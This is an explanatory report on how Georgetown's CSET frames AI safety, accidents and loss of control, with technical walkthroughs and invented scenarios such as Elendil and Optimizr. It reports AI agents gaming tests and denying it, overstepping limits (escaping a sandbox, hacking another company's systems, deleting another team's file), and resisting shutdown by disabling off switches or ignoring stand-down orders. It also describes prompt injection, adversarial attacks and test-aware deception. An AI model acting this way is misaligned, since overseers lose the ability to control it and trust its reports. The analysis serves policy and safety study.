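# How Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology Treats AI Safety, Accidents and Loss of Control

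## What is CSET, and what does it mean to treat AI safety as a security matter?

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Washington, D.C., that studies how new technologies, especially artificial intelligence, affect national and international security. It is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, which opened it in January 2019. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Dewey Murdick, who had led CSET's data science, succeeded him. Helen Toner, another member of the founding team, became interim executive director on September 2, 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025), and has since become executive director.

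CSET writes for people who make decisions in government. In Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, from 2019, Matheny recalled having to decide as an official which technologies the country should develop and which it should guard against, usually with less data and analysis than the decision deserved. CSET was to supply what had been missing, from offices next to the Capitol. Its staff also brief officials and work with them on legislation, as Toner explained in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), and they testify. In April 2026 Toner told the Senate Judiciary Committee about "distillation attacks", in which, CSET (2026) reported, Chinese firms had targeted leading American AI companies. (Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.)

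On its website in August 2026, CSET listed ten research areas: Applications, Assessment, Biotech, Compete, CyberAI, Data, Peer Watch, Regions, Supply Chains and Workforce. AI safety is one strand of CSET's work, but none of these areas is named for it. Peer Watch follows China's technology programs. According to CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Applications team went through nearly 3,000 Chinese military contract awards for AI to see which companies supply the People's Liberation Army. CyberAI covers hacking, disinformation and the ways machine learning fails. CSET's money comes from outside the university. Its launch was funded by a grant of $55 million over five years, described in Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Further grants from the same foundation (now Coefficient Giving) took the total past $100 million. The largest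 donors of 2025 were Google.org and Craig Falls.

### How a machine-learning system learns, and why it comes without a guarantee

CSET's writing on safety starts from how engineers build AI systems. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) uses the invented example of Elendil, a targeting aid that picks out enemy vehicles in drone footage for the US Air Force.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. Nobody can write down a rule that separates an armored truck from a school bus in every light and from every angle, so the engineers behind a system like Elendil would collect many pictures, have people label them, and let an algorithm find the rule. The algorithm adjusts a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a strength called its "weight". A picture enters the network as a set of numbers, passes through the layers, and comes out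 as a score for each possible label. At first the weights are arbitrary, and so are the scores. A formula called the loss function turns each wrong answer into a penalty. The algorithm works out how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, shifts the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats the process with more pictures. Engineers don't specify the features that the network learns to detect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey written by more than 100 experts for governments, the early layers of an image model may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects.

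Chatbots learn the same way from text. CSET's *Why Do AI Systems Misbehave?*, published in July 2026, gives the example of a model that continues "to be or not to" with the word "the". The loss is high, and the update makes "be" more likely next time. A later stage, post-training, adjusts the model to people's judgments of its answers. Post-training can also cause problems. In April 2025 it made ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI had to withdraw the change.

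Training therefore produces a very long list of numbers that fits the examples. In the overview to its explainers on AI safety, CSET contrasts this with aircraft and cars, where control theory lets engineers validate a complex design and guarantee an extremely low chance of failure. Modern machine learning offers no similar guarantee, because training only lowers the penalty on the pictures in the collection. It contains no definition of a vehicle and puts no limit on the answers for pictures unlike the ones it used. Testing on fresh pictures helps, but a score of 99 percent, say, is evidence only about pictures of the same sort as those in the test.

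A model can also score well on a test for the wrong reason. CSET's explainer describes a chest X-ray model that relied on hospital watermarks instead of anatomy, so it predicted disease from where the image came from. Such a model could pass any test that used images from the same hospitals. Fixing a model is also uncertain, because the causes of misbehavior interact and a fix for one fault may enable a new attack. CSET's claim about guarantees has held up well as systems have grown more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence up to December 2025, found that current techniques can reduce failure rates, but not to the level that many high-stakes settings require.

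### Accident, misuse and loss of control

An *AI accident* is harm from an AI system that nobody intended. Suppose the Air Force trains Elendil on footage from a dry region and then uses it in a snowy one. The new footage differs from the training data, which engineers call distributional shift, and Elendil mislabels a row of school buses as enemy trucks. Analysts in a hurry trust the label and order a strike.

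*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. For example, an officer could use Elendil against the cars of opposition politicians. The system may work perfectly in such a case, and better accuracy, which fixes the snow problem, makes misuse worse.

Weapons complicate the definition because they are meant to cause harm. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a CSET study of recorded incidents, Hoffmann (2025) uses "misuse" only for cases where the user intends harm and the developer did not. Hoffmann classes targeting systems separately as "harm by design", because both developer and user intend the harm, and accepts that armed forces may lawfully use them against combatants. For an air force, a safe Elendil is one that harms only the people its users may lawfully attack and mean to attack.

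Accidents and hostile acts are also harder to tell apart in war than elsewhere. In Arnold and Toner's story, insurgents steal Elendil's source code and use it to work out which patterns the system will misread. They paint "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles and "enemy" patterns on school buses. The strikes kill 140 children, and the insurgents' convoy escapes. Arnold and Toner count this as an AI accident, caused by a failure of robustness (the capacity to keep working within safe limits when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile). Hoffmann's scheme classes attacks on AI systems as intentional harm. Both classifications make sense. The insurgents intended the deaths, which fits Hoffmann's category. But the Air Force did not, and an engineer fixing the system would face much the same weakness whether snow or paint had exposed it.

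*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. The concern applies mainly to agents, which pursue a goal through many steps and can use tools along the way, and much less to systems like image classifiers, which only label pictures. For example, a successor to Elendil might be assigned to keep a supply road open, with the authority to send out drones, move data between networks and write its own software. If it selects whichever plan best keeps the road open, it may choose one in which the commander's order to stand down never takes effect, even though no enemy has interfered and no programmer asked for disobedience. The general argument is called instrumental convergence. It holds that staying in operation, gathering resources and resisting interference are useful for almost any goal, so a sufficiently goal-directed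 agent will tend to do them. Whether real agents choose plans in this way is an empirical question.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls such a case active loss of control. It distinguishes this from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions, out of trust or competitive pressure, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. A headquarters could lose control passively even if its planning agent never resisted an order.

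Official definitions of loss of control vary in strictness. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that draws on safety engineering, compares two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a stricter definition, under which the systems must be outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

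An event in July 2026 falls between the two. OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had left their isolated test environment, gained internet access without permission and broken into another company's systems to cheat on a cybersecurity test. *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, stresses that no human directed them. By acting without human direction, the models met half of the definition above, but they met the other half only until people detected the intrusion and dealt with it. Uuk and colleagues cite a scale that grades cases by their severity and by how hard they are to interrupt. This one would probably count as a "deviation", the mildest of three grades.

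The wider evidence is uneven. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged the risk "weakly plausible". They used that phrase to rate the quality and direction of the evidence, not to estimate probability. Their rating is based on systems available up to mid-2025, before the July incident. The evidence was weak mostly because the test settings were artificial and may not predict what a system does in real use.

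Loss of control resembles a large accident in that nobody intends it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it beside ordinary unreliability under "malfunctions". It is still useful to separate the two, because testing and shutdown work less well against a capable agent. An engineer worried about the snow problem can test Elendil on snow, and a commander who sees it go wrong can switch it off. But models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, according to the same report, so passing a test is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. An off switch also fails if the system can work around it.

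### What a security frame selects

A *security frame* treats AI safety as a matter of national security, to be judged by what it means for states, armed forces and critical systems. Much of CSET's agenda follows from this choice, including its focus on adversaries, as in the work on Chinese military contracts, and on critical systems. Arnold and Toner are concerned with machine learning in power plants, hospitals, financial markets and weapons, where one failure can cripple whatever depends on it. The frame also raises the question of state capacity, meaning whether a government has the data, staff and testing facilities to act on a known danger.

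Britain offers an example of what may be left out when AI safety is treated as a security matter. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, named chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns, and stated that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported the alarm that followed. The government's list also omits accidents and loss of control, since every specific danger on it is something a person does with AI. The minister responsible, Peter Kyle, insisted, however, that the institute's work would not change.

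CSET also studies AI harms that have little to do with national security. Hoffmann's study covers a risk-scoring algorithm that wrongly rated Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones, and a faulty program in Arkansas that cut home care for disabled people.

Treating AI safety as a security matter can also support arguments against caution. If a rival may get ahead, delay is itself a danger, which officials have to weigh against the danger of a system that does not do what they intended. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted in CNAS (2026), states that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Open Philanthropy had argued nearly the reverse when it funded CSET's launch. Its grant notice complained that national security officials often focus too much on technological superiority, which is not the same as security.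 Superiority, it argued, does nothing to prevent accidents or effects such as an arms race, and pursuing it single-mindedly could make both more likely.

Loss of control fits this frame awkwardly, because it can happen without an adversary and, for most of CSET's existence, analysts had no incident to study. Yet an agent that an army cannot stop would be a security problem by anyone's standard. In 2019 Matheny thought such fears were misplaced for the systems of the day. He considered them too brittle to become Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, and more likely to produce "digital Flubber", after the uncontrollable rubbery goo in another film. By 2025 Toner thought the gap between hypothetical systems and ones that researchers can work with and test was much smaller. She wanted CSET to do more on the most capable models, but said most of the staff were not "AGI-pilled",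 meaning convinced that human-level AI is close. A director's remarks in an interview don't show what the institution has published. How far have CSET's own publications dealt with the possibility that people lose control of AI, compared with the reliable use of AI by governments and armed forces?

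## What do robustness, specification and assurance mean in CSET's explainers?

CSET's fullest technical account of AI safety is *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of five short papers for policymakers. Tim Rudner, a doctoral student in computer science at Oxford when the series began, wrote it with Helen Toner. The first two papers are an overview and a paper on hostile inputs. The other three are *Interpretability in Machine Learning* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), *Specification in Machine Learning* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) and *Reliable Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Rudner and Toner, 2024).

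The overview sorts the technical problems into three groups. *Robustness* means that a system keeps working within safe limits in unfamiliar settings. *Specification* means making its behavior match its designers' intentions. *Assurance*, in the overview, means that its operators can easily analyze and understand it. CSET sets aside how to fit an AI system into existing networks and how to train its operators, though it grants that both deserve attention. This is a real limit because a purely technical account leaves out the people who use the system. In the Elendil story, the model's mistake led to a strike because hurried analysts trusted it.

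### Where the three categories came from

CSET took the scheme from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. An earlier list appeared in a 2016 paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," by researchers from Google, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. Sodhani (2018) summarizes the paper as covering five sources of accidents: harmful side effects, reward hacking, unsafe exploration, changes in the data, and the difficulty of supervising a system on work that people cannot easily check.

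Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, then built a set of small games at DeepMind, each of which exposes one safety problem. They spoke of a robustness problem if the agent's reward measured what its designers wanted, and of a specification problem if it did not. In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and others on DeepMind's safety team set out the full scheme, with assurance as the third part. (Rudner and Toner thank Maini for comments on their specification brief.)

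The organizers of *Safe Machine Learning*, a workshop at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, credit Ortega and colleagues with the scheme and describe assurance as monitoring, understanding and controlling a system before and during its operation. CSET's overview covers only understanding. Arnold and Toner's accident brief of July 2021 also includes monitoring and control, so two CSET publications from the same year use "assurance" in different senses. Toner and Acharya (2022) mapped the research literature on robustness, interpretability and reward learning for CSET in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. Interpretability again replaced DeepMind's broader category of assurance.

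### Robustness against strange and hostile inputs

A model may by chance receive an input unlike its training data. CSET's robustness brief gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs in black-and-white pictures. It will probably work on color pictures too, but it can't recognize a fish if its training data included none. People can't always predict which differences from the training data will affect the model's performance.

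This is distributional shift, the problem Elendil had in the snow. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that is trained on San Francisco roads and then has to drive in a Boston winter. Engineers who know the car is going to Boston can collect snowy footage first, but they can't prepare this way for changes that nobody foresees.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. Suppose a picture is a list of numbers *x*, and the model gives it the correct label *y*. An adversarial example is a second picture, *x* + *δ*, that the model labels differently, even though *δ* changes each number by at most a small limit *ε*. The limit is meant to keep the change small enough that a person would still label the picture *y*.

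A linear model shows why small changes can have a large effect. Suppose a simplified Elendil has 1,000 inputs, each between 0 and 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results to get a score, and reports an enemy truck if the score is above zero. The weights average 0.01 in size, and some are positive and some negative. An attacker may change each input by at most 0.1. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every input that has a positive weight and raises every input that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 on average, but 1,000 of them lower it by 1.0. A truck that scored 0.6 now scores −0.4, and Elendil doesn't report it.

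Random noise of the same size does far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight is 0.01 in size and each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, the score typically changes by about 0.1 × 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.03. The deliberate attack is about thirty times stronger, so an engineer who tests Elendil on noisy pictures could wrongly conclude that it is very stable. The gap widens as pictures get larger because, with weights of the same size, the effect of an attack grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number.

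Deep networks behave roughly linearly over small changes to their inputs, so the attacker can calculate how steeply the score rises or falls with each input and use those slopes in place of a linear model's weights. This is easiest with a copy of the model, which is why the theft of Elendil's code matters in Arnold and Toner's story.

The usual defense is to include the attack in training. For each picture, the algorithm searches for the most damaging change within the limit, then adjusts the model to handle the altered picture correctly. This helps against the kind of change the engineers searched for, but it offers little assurance against the insurgents' painted patterns, which alter a few parts of the picture a great deal and so exceed the small limit *ε* in the definition.

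Agents that read web pages and email face a text version of the same problem, called prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in ordinary content. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tests for it in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that opened on December 1, 2026. According to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, the chance of hijacking a model over 15 different attacks was 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 2.3 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The gap suggests that developers can do a lot to protect models from hostile inputs, and that some haven't done so.

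### A model that knows when it may be wrong

A system that makes mistakes is less dangerous if it warns of them. Rudner and Toner devote the last paper in the series to this idea, called uncertainty quantification. Their standard is *calibration*. For example, 80 percent of the predictions a model makes with 80 percent confidence should be correct.

Suppose Elendil marks 1,000 vehicles as enemy trucks with 90 percent confidence, and 700 of the labels turn out to be right. The commander expected 100 mistakes and got 300, so Elendil is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If the error is constant, engineers can correct the display to read 70 percent. But they measured the error on one kind of footage, and it may differ in snow. Rudner and Toner think a system can be calibrated in the laboratory, and that the real difficulty is keeping it calibrated when the data change.

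Calibration is also a weaker property than accuracy. If 30 percent of a clinic's patients have a retinal disease, a model that gives every patient a 30 percent chance is perfectly calibrated but useless for diagnosis. A good model must also distinguish between patients, so that the doctor can treat someone with a 0.1 percent risk differently from someone with a 30 percent risk.

A classifier's scores look like confidence levels but are poor substitutes for them. Training rewards correct labels more than accurate probabilities, so a score of 99.9 percent doesn't necessarily mean a better chance of being right than a score of 95 percent. The scores must also add up to 100 percent across the available labels. Rudner and Toner give the example of a machine that reads zip codes and is shown a squashed bug. It must divide the 100 percent among the ten digits because it has no "none of these" option.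 Adding that option would not solve the problem, because nobody can collect examples of everything that isn't a digit.

They review four ways to improve a model's uncertainty estimates. In deterministic methods, engineers show the model unrelated data during training and teach it to report high uncertainty on that data. The model may still be confidently wrong about other unfamiliar inputs, such as a scan from a different hospital's equipment. An ensemble consists of several models trained on the same task, and disagreement among them is a measure of uncertainty. If five models put the chance that a vehicle is hostile between 90 and 94 percent, the user has some reason to trust them. If their answers range from 20 to 95 percent, a person should check. Ensembles often work well, but they require more computation, and all the models may make the same mistake.

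Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. In a simple version, engineers run a weather model on days it hasn't seen, find the margin of error that covers 95 percent of them, and add that margin to every new forecast. About 95 in 100 of these ranges will contain the true temperature, provided the new days resemble the old ones. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply under distributional shift, which is the main reason for wanting a warning. Bayesian inference, the remaining method, replaces each fixed weight in the network with a range of possible values and their probabilities. Nobody can do the exact calculation for a modern network, and the approximations lose the guarantee.

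Rudner and Toner still recommend these methods as an extra layer of safety because they help in most settings. They add that the usefulness of an uncertainty estimate can depend on how displays are designed and how users are trained, so their account includes the human operators that the overview had left out. CSET's *Key Takeaways for "Key Concepts in AI Safety"*, a one-page summary, also presents good estimates as a way to keep people from relying too much on AI.

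### Specification and its loopholes

Robustness and calibration concern how well a system does the right task, but a system may also do the wrong task well. Rudner and Toner distinguish three things that a designer might hope are identical. The *ideal specification* is what the designer wants, for example a robot that moves a mug across a room quickly without breaking anything. The *design specification* is what the designer writes into the system, perhaps a formula that deducts points for slowness, putting the mug in the wrong place, and coming too close to other objects. The *revealed specification* is what the robot does in use.

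The design specification is nearly always a simplified stand-in, or proxy, for the ideal, because nobody can write down "don't break anything" as a formula that covers every object in every room. A learning algorithm searches for behavior that scores well on the proxy, and if the proxy has a loophole, a good enough search will find it. This is reward hacking, which Rudner and Toner call specification gaming. In one of their examples, a boat in a racing game earned more points by circling a harbor and repeatedly catching fire than by finishing the race. In another, a program won at tic-tac-toe by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. Better algorithms can make this problem worse because they search more thoroughly.

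Rudner and Toner tell policymakers not to worry much about cases like the boat, which engineers usually notice before anyone uses the system. They are more concerned about failures that emerge slowly or at large scale. Social media companies trained their systems to keep users engaged, and for some users extremist material was very engaging. Amazon trained a hiring tool on the résumés of past hires. The tool learned to give higher scores to applicants who resembled those hires, so it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

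Engineers can avoid writing a formula by letting the system learn from people. In learning from demonstrations, the system copies what a person does, as a self-driving car might copy human drivers. This method works only for tasks that people can perform. In learning from feedback, people compare two of the system's attempts and choose the better one. One experiment used hundreds of these comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

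The algorithm uses the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which scores each attempt. In a common version, the chance that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*), where *a* and *b* are the two scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts people will choose A about 73 percent of the time. The algorithm adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices, then trains the main system to produce attempts with high scores.

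This method has become a standard part of how companies train chatbots, but the specification problem remains in the reward model, which is itself a proxy. It measures what people approve of when they compare answers, which can be far from what is good for them, as the flattering version of ChatGPT showed. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) explicitly assumes that a system can learn users' intentions accurately enough.

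Rudner and Toner also describe inverse reward design, in which the system treats its objective as imperfect evidence of what the designer wanted. Suppose the mug robot's formula doesn't mention carpets because the test room had none. An ordinary robot would drag a wet mop across a carpet without penalty. A robot built on inverse reward design would take into account that the formula came from a room without carpets and might not reflect the designer's wishes about them, so it would hold back or ask. In experiments, the approach has made systems more cautious and more inclined to seek correction. However, it is hard to apply in practice, and neither it nor human feedback guarantees that the revealed specification will match the ideal one.

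### How often today's agents cheat

The specification brief ends by advising that machine learning will suit only narrow, tightly prescribed settings until researchers get much better at conveying complicated objectives. Companies went ahead anyway, and five years later they sell agents that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. These agents still show crude reward hacking like that in the boat-in-the-harbor example.

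This happens because developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries many approaches and the algorithm strengthens those that earn a reward. NIST, the US government's standards agency, warns that developers must design the training tasks carefully or the model will learn unintended solutions that score well. For example, if a programming task rewards code that passes automatic tests, an agent can earn the reward by writing good code or by writing code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers.

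Gray Swan measures how often agents take such shortcuts. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, its test uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It counts tampering with the scoring, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of files, deleted a file of 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. The results for 20 models differ enormously:

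| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The order near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1 percent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, but chance cannot explain the gap between 4 percent and 60 percent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, which is a reason for other groups to repeat the public tests.

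The figures also show why it is useful to distinguish robustness from specification. Google's newest models are among the best at resisting hostile instructions, but they cheat more than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a buyer who looked at only one of the two tests could easily choose badly.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, by Kunvar Thaman, found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that training suppresses cheating only as long as an honest solution is within reach. Closing loopholes in the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 percent to 0.8 percent. This supports Rudner and Toner's advice that officials ask what perverse behavior an objective could encourage. But closing loopholes removes the opportunity to cheat and may not change a model's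 tendency to do so.

Catching a cheat may not be enough to prevent more cheating either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, a third of them cheated before seeing anyone else's attempt. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent did. The cheating also carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of the agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

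Rudner and Toner expected that as long as machine learning stayed in simple applications, people would detect most specification failures quickly and the rest would do little damage. Vaid's results suggest that quick detection protects much less once agents work in groups.

### What interpretability can show

Assurance is supposed to reveal such problems before they do harm. In CSET's series, it mainly means interpretability, the study of how to understand a model's decisions. Rudner and Toner begin with systems that people can already understand. An aircraft's autopilot may follow written rules, such as raising the nose when it drops, and an investigator can see which rule applied. A linear model that predicts salary from age and schooling has one weight for each, so anyone can see which counts for more.

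A deep network has millions or billions of weights, and none of them stands for anything as simple as age. Rudner and Toner think the common term "black box" is misleading, because researchers can inspect every number in the network and know exactly what arithmetic it performs. But they struggle to connect the numbers to ideas people care about, such as why the network mistook a cat for a dog.

One popular tool is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the label. Like the adversarial attack described above, a simple version calculates how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. It then colors in the pixels with the largest values. For a German shepherd, the map may highlight the muzzle. For a sailboat, it may highlight the sea as well as the boat, which suggests that the model could fail on a boat in a parking lot. A saliency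 map could also have revealed that the chest X-ray model relied on hospital watermarks.

A saliency map gives an investigator a suspicion to follow up, but it doesn't show what would have changed the answer, or whether the model is accurate, fair or reliable overall. Tools that produce images of what each layer of a network responds to have the same limits. Researchers don't agree on what "interpretable" means, which makes progress hard to measure. CSET returned to this difficulty in a February 2025 report on how researchers test their explanations.

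In 2021 Rudner and Toner thought the best option might be to use simpler models wherever possible. They were thinking about institutions as much as engineering, since a bank customer can ask why the bank set a low credit limit, and a soldier may have to explain an action to a court-martial. The advice is sound for credit scoring, where a simple model may do nearly as well as a complicated one, but it is little help with analyzing drone footage or building a general-purpose agent, because no simple model can do either.

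### A system with its own goals

In principle, the three categories can also describe a system that pursues goals of its own. The gap between the ideal and the revealed specification covers any behavior that the designers didn't want, whatever caused it. Suppose Elendil's successor is rewarded in training for keeping a road open, and always does this by keeping its drones in the air. Even if the designers' formula is correct, the system might come out of training with a tendency to keep drones in the air as an end in itself.

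Rudner and Toner recognize that a system's behavior usually differs from both the ideal and the design. They trace the difference to objectives that are hard to express, tasks with many steps, and situations that nobody foresaw. Without better methods, they write, machines will obey "the letter, not the spirit" of their designers' rules. They compare this to the genie in the lamp, an example they take from a 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell uses the genie to illustrate the danger of a highly capable machine that has slightly wrong goals and protects its own existence, but the specification brief leaves out the self-protection.

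Modern agents don't always follow even the literal wording of an instruction. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their written reasoning. The brief covers only one kind of instruction, the training objective, but a present-day agent is shaped by rewards in training and then also receives requests from users. When the two conflict, the agent may do what training rewarded instead of what the user asked.

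Shutdown is harder to classify. The organizers of the ICLR workshop list "interruptibility" under assurance and explain that an agent may learn to avoid interruptions if they reduce its reward. Suppose that an agent earns 10 points for finishing a task, that a supervisor stops half of all attempts, and that the agent loses 1 point for disabling the off switch. An agent that leaves the switch alone earns 5 points on average, and an agent that disables it earns 9. Training on points alone will favor the second agent, even if it has no malice or fear of death. Leike and colleagues had classified this as a specification problem, since the points fail to reflect the designers' wish to keep the switch working. DeepMind's researchers named the problem under both classifications, but CSET's overview, which reduces assurance to understanding, has no obvious place for it. The accident brief's broader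 definition does.

Deception is a more serious problem because it makes the tests that the other categories depend on less reliable. Suppose that 10 out of 100 systems are unsafe, and that safe systems pass a test 95 percent of the time while unsafe ones pass 20 percent of the time. About 88 systems will pass, and only 2 of those will be unsafe, so the test cuts the risk from 10 percent to about 2 percent. Now suppose that the unsafe systems can recognize the test and behave well until it is over, so they also pass 95 percent of the time. Then 10 percent of the systems that pass will still be unsafe.

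Rudner and Toner warn of failures that stay hidden during testing, but they mean failures that take time or large numbers of users to appear. Their briefs on specification, interpretability and uncertainty do not consider a system that behaves well because it is being tested. In the uncertainty brief, written after ChatGPT's release, they treat a confidence score as an estimate that may be inaccurate, but do not consider that a system might have reason to distort it. Leike and colleagues at DeepMind had considered a similar possibility in 2017. One of their games checks whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent.

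In 2021 it was reasonable to leave this out of an introduction for officials, who were mostly buying systems that sorted pictures or ranked products. The omission matters more now. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability tests and explains that a model may seem to have a skill when it has only exploited the task. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models the institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes another British evaluation, in which agents took unauthorized actions online.

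A false denial means that testers cannot rely on the model's own account of what it did and have to monitor its actions. DeepMind's version of assurance included this monitoring, but CSET's overview leaves it out. A false denial doesn't prove that the model has a lasting plan to mislead people, because training may have favored answers that sound cooperative. Gray Swan's classification goes further by listing reward hacking under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks, next to chemical and biological weapons.

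## How did CSET expect AI accidents to happen, and what did it propose?

CSET's explainers describe how a model fails. The policy brief *AI Accidents*, which Arnold and Toner published in July 2021, covers the consequences when the failing model is part of a power grid, a hospital network or a weapon. They thought officials had to act early because organizations keep software for a long time. Airlines and federal agencies were still running programs in COBOL, a language from 1960, so a fragile model from 2020 could easily still be making decisions decades later.

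The brief contains twelve short stories about invented accidents. Six illustrate failures of robustness, three of specification and three of assurance. Only two, the Elendil strike and a false missile alarm, are military. The others involve civilian systems such as driverless taxis, a chemical plant and an oil-tanker-sized ship in fog.

### Three accidents, step by step

In the missile story, US Strategic Command runs a defense system called Global Eye, which fires interceptors on its own when it detects a launch with high certainty. Unusual weather over the Bering Strait produces a glare on the horizon. Global Eye mistakes the glare for a series of launches and fires interceptors. Chinese radar picks them up and, thinking they are under attack, Chinese commanders order a retaliatory strike.

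Misreading the glare is a robustness failure, but it would not start a war on its own. Global Eye also has to assign high confidence to the error and be able to fire without human approval, and the Chinese commanders have to assume the worst. Better training data might prevent the misreading. Requiring a person to approve each launch could stop the accident even if the model were wrong, and a phone call to Beijing might stop it even after the interceptors were in the air.

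The story draws on a Soviet false alarm of September 26, 1983, which Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. A satellite system reported that the United States had launched missiles. The Soviet Union was already on alert because its military had shot down an airliner bound for Seoul three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. The satellites had actually detected sunlight on cloud tops. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. Arnold and Toner's version describes roughly the same event but leaves out Petrov.

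Toner considered the armed forces a particularly high-risk area, Yasmin Tadjdeh reported in *How AI Could Go Disastrously Wrong* (*National Defense* magazine, September 2021). Toner explained that failures are more likely there and that weapons make the consequences worse. Toner named robustness as a top concern, which makes sense for an air force because it can't collect training data from a future war.

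The chip-factory story is about specification. Managers at ChipCorp tell a program called Optimizr to minimize unplanned outages on the packaging line this quarter. Optimizr runs thousands of simulations a minute to find the best plan, then sends commands to the factory's six lithography machines, each worth over $100 million. The machines overheat and melt. With no chips to package, the packaging line never starts, so it can't have an unplanned outage, and the company goes bankrupt.

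Suppose the program loses one point for each unplanned outage, and normal running would bring three outages in the quarter. Normal running scores −3 and a ruined factory scores 0, so the program gets a higher score by ruining the factory. If the managers also award one point for each day the line runs, 90 days of normal running score 87 and a ruined factory still scores 0. The managers can easily make this fix, but only after someone notices the loophole.

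Arnold and Toner cite two inspirations for this story. One is a 2013 paper by Tom Murphy about a program that learned to play Nintendo games and paused Tetris forever when it was about to lose. The other is a cyberattack that damaged a German steel mill. Neither is a case of software wrecking a factory to meet a target, since the game program hurt nobody and people carried out the attack on the mill. Another weakness is that the machines melt because of a mechanical flaw nobody knew about, yet Optimizr plans with simulations based on the plant's schematics and sensor data. The software could have chosen the meltdown as a plan only if those data implied the flaw and no engineer had noticed.

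The third story concerns Routr, which directs New York's ambulances to hospitals with room. It works very well through a bad flu season in November and December. On January 1 it starts sending calls from all over the city to a few hospitals in Queens, and by morning patients are dying in ambulances stuck in traffic outside. The dispatchers noticed the strange pattern overnight but did not intervene because, one of them explains, Routr's earlier weird decisions had "always turned out to be genius."

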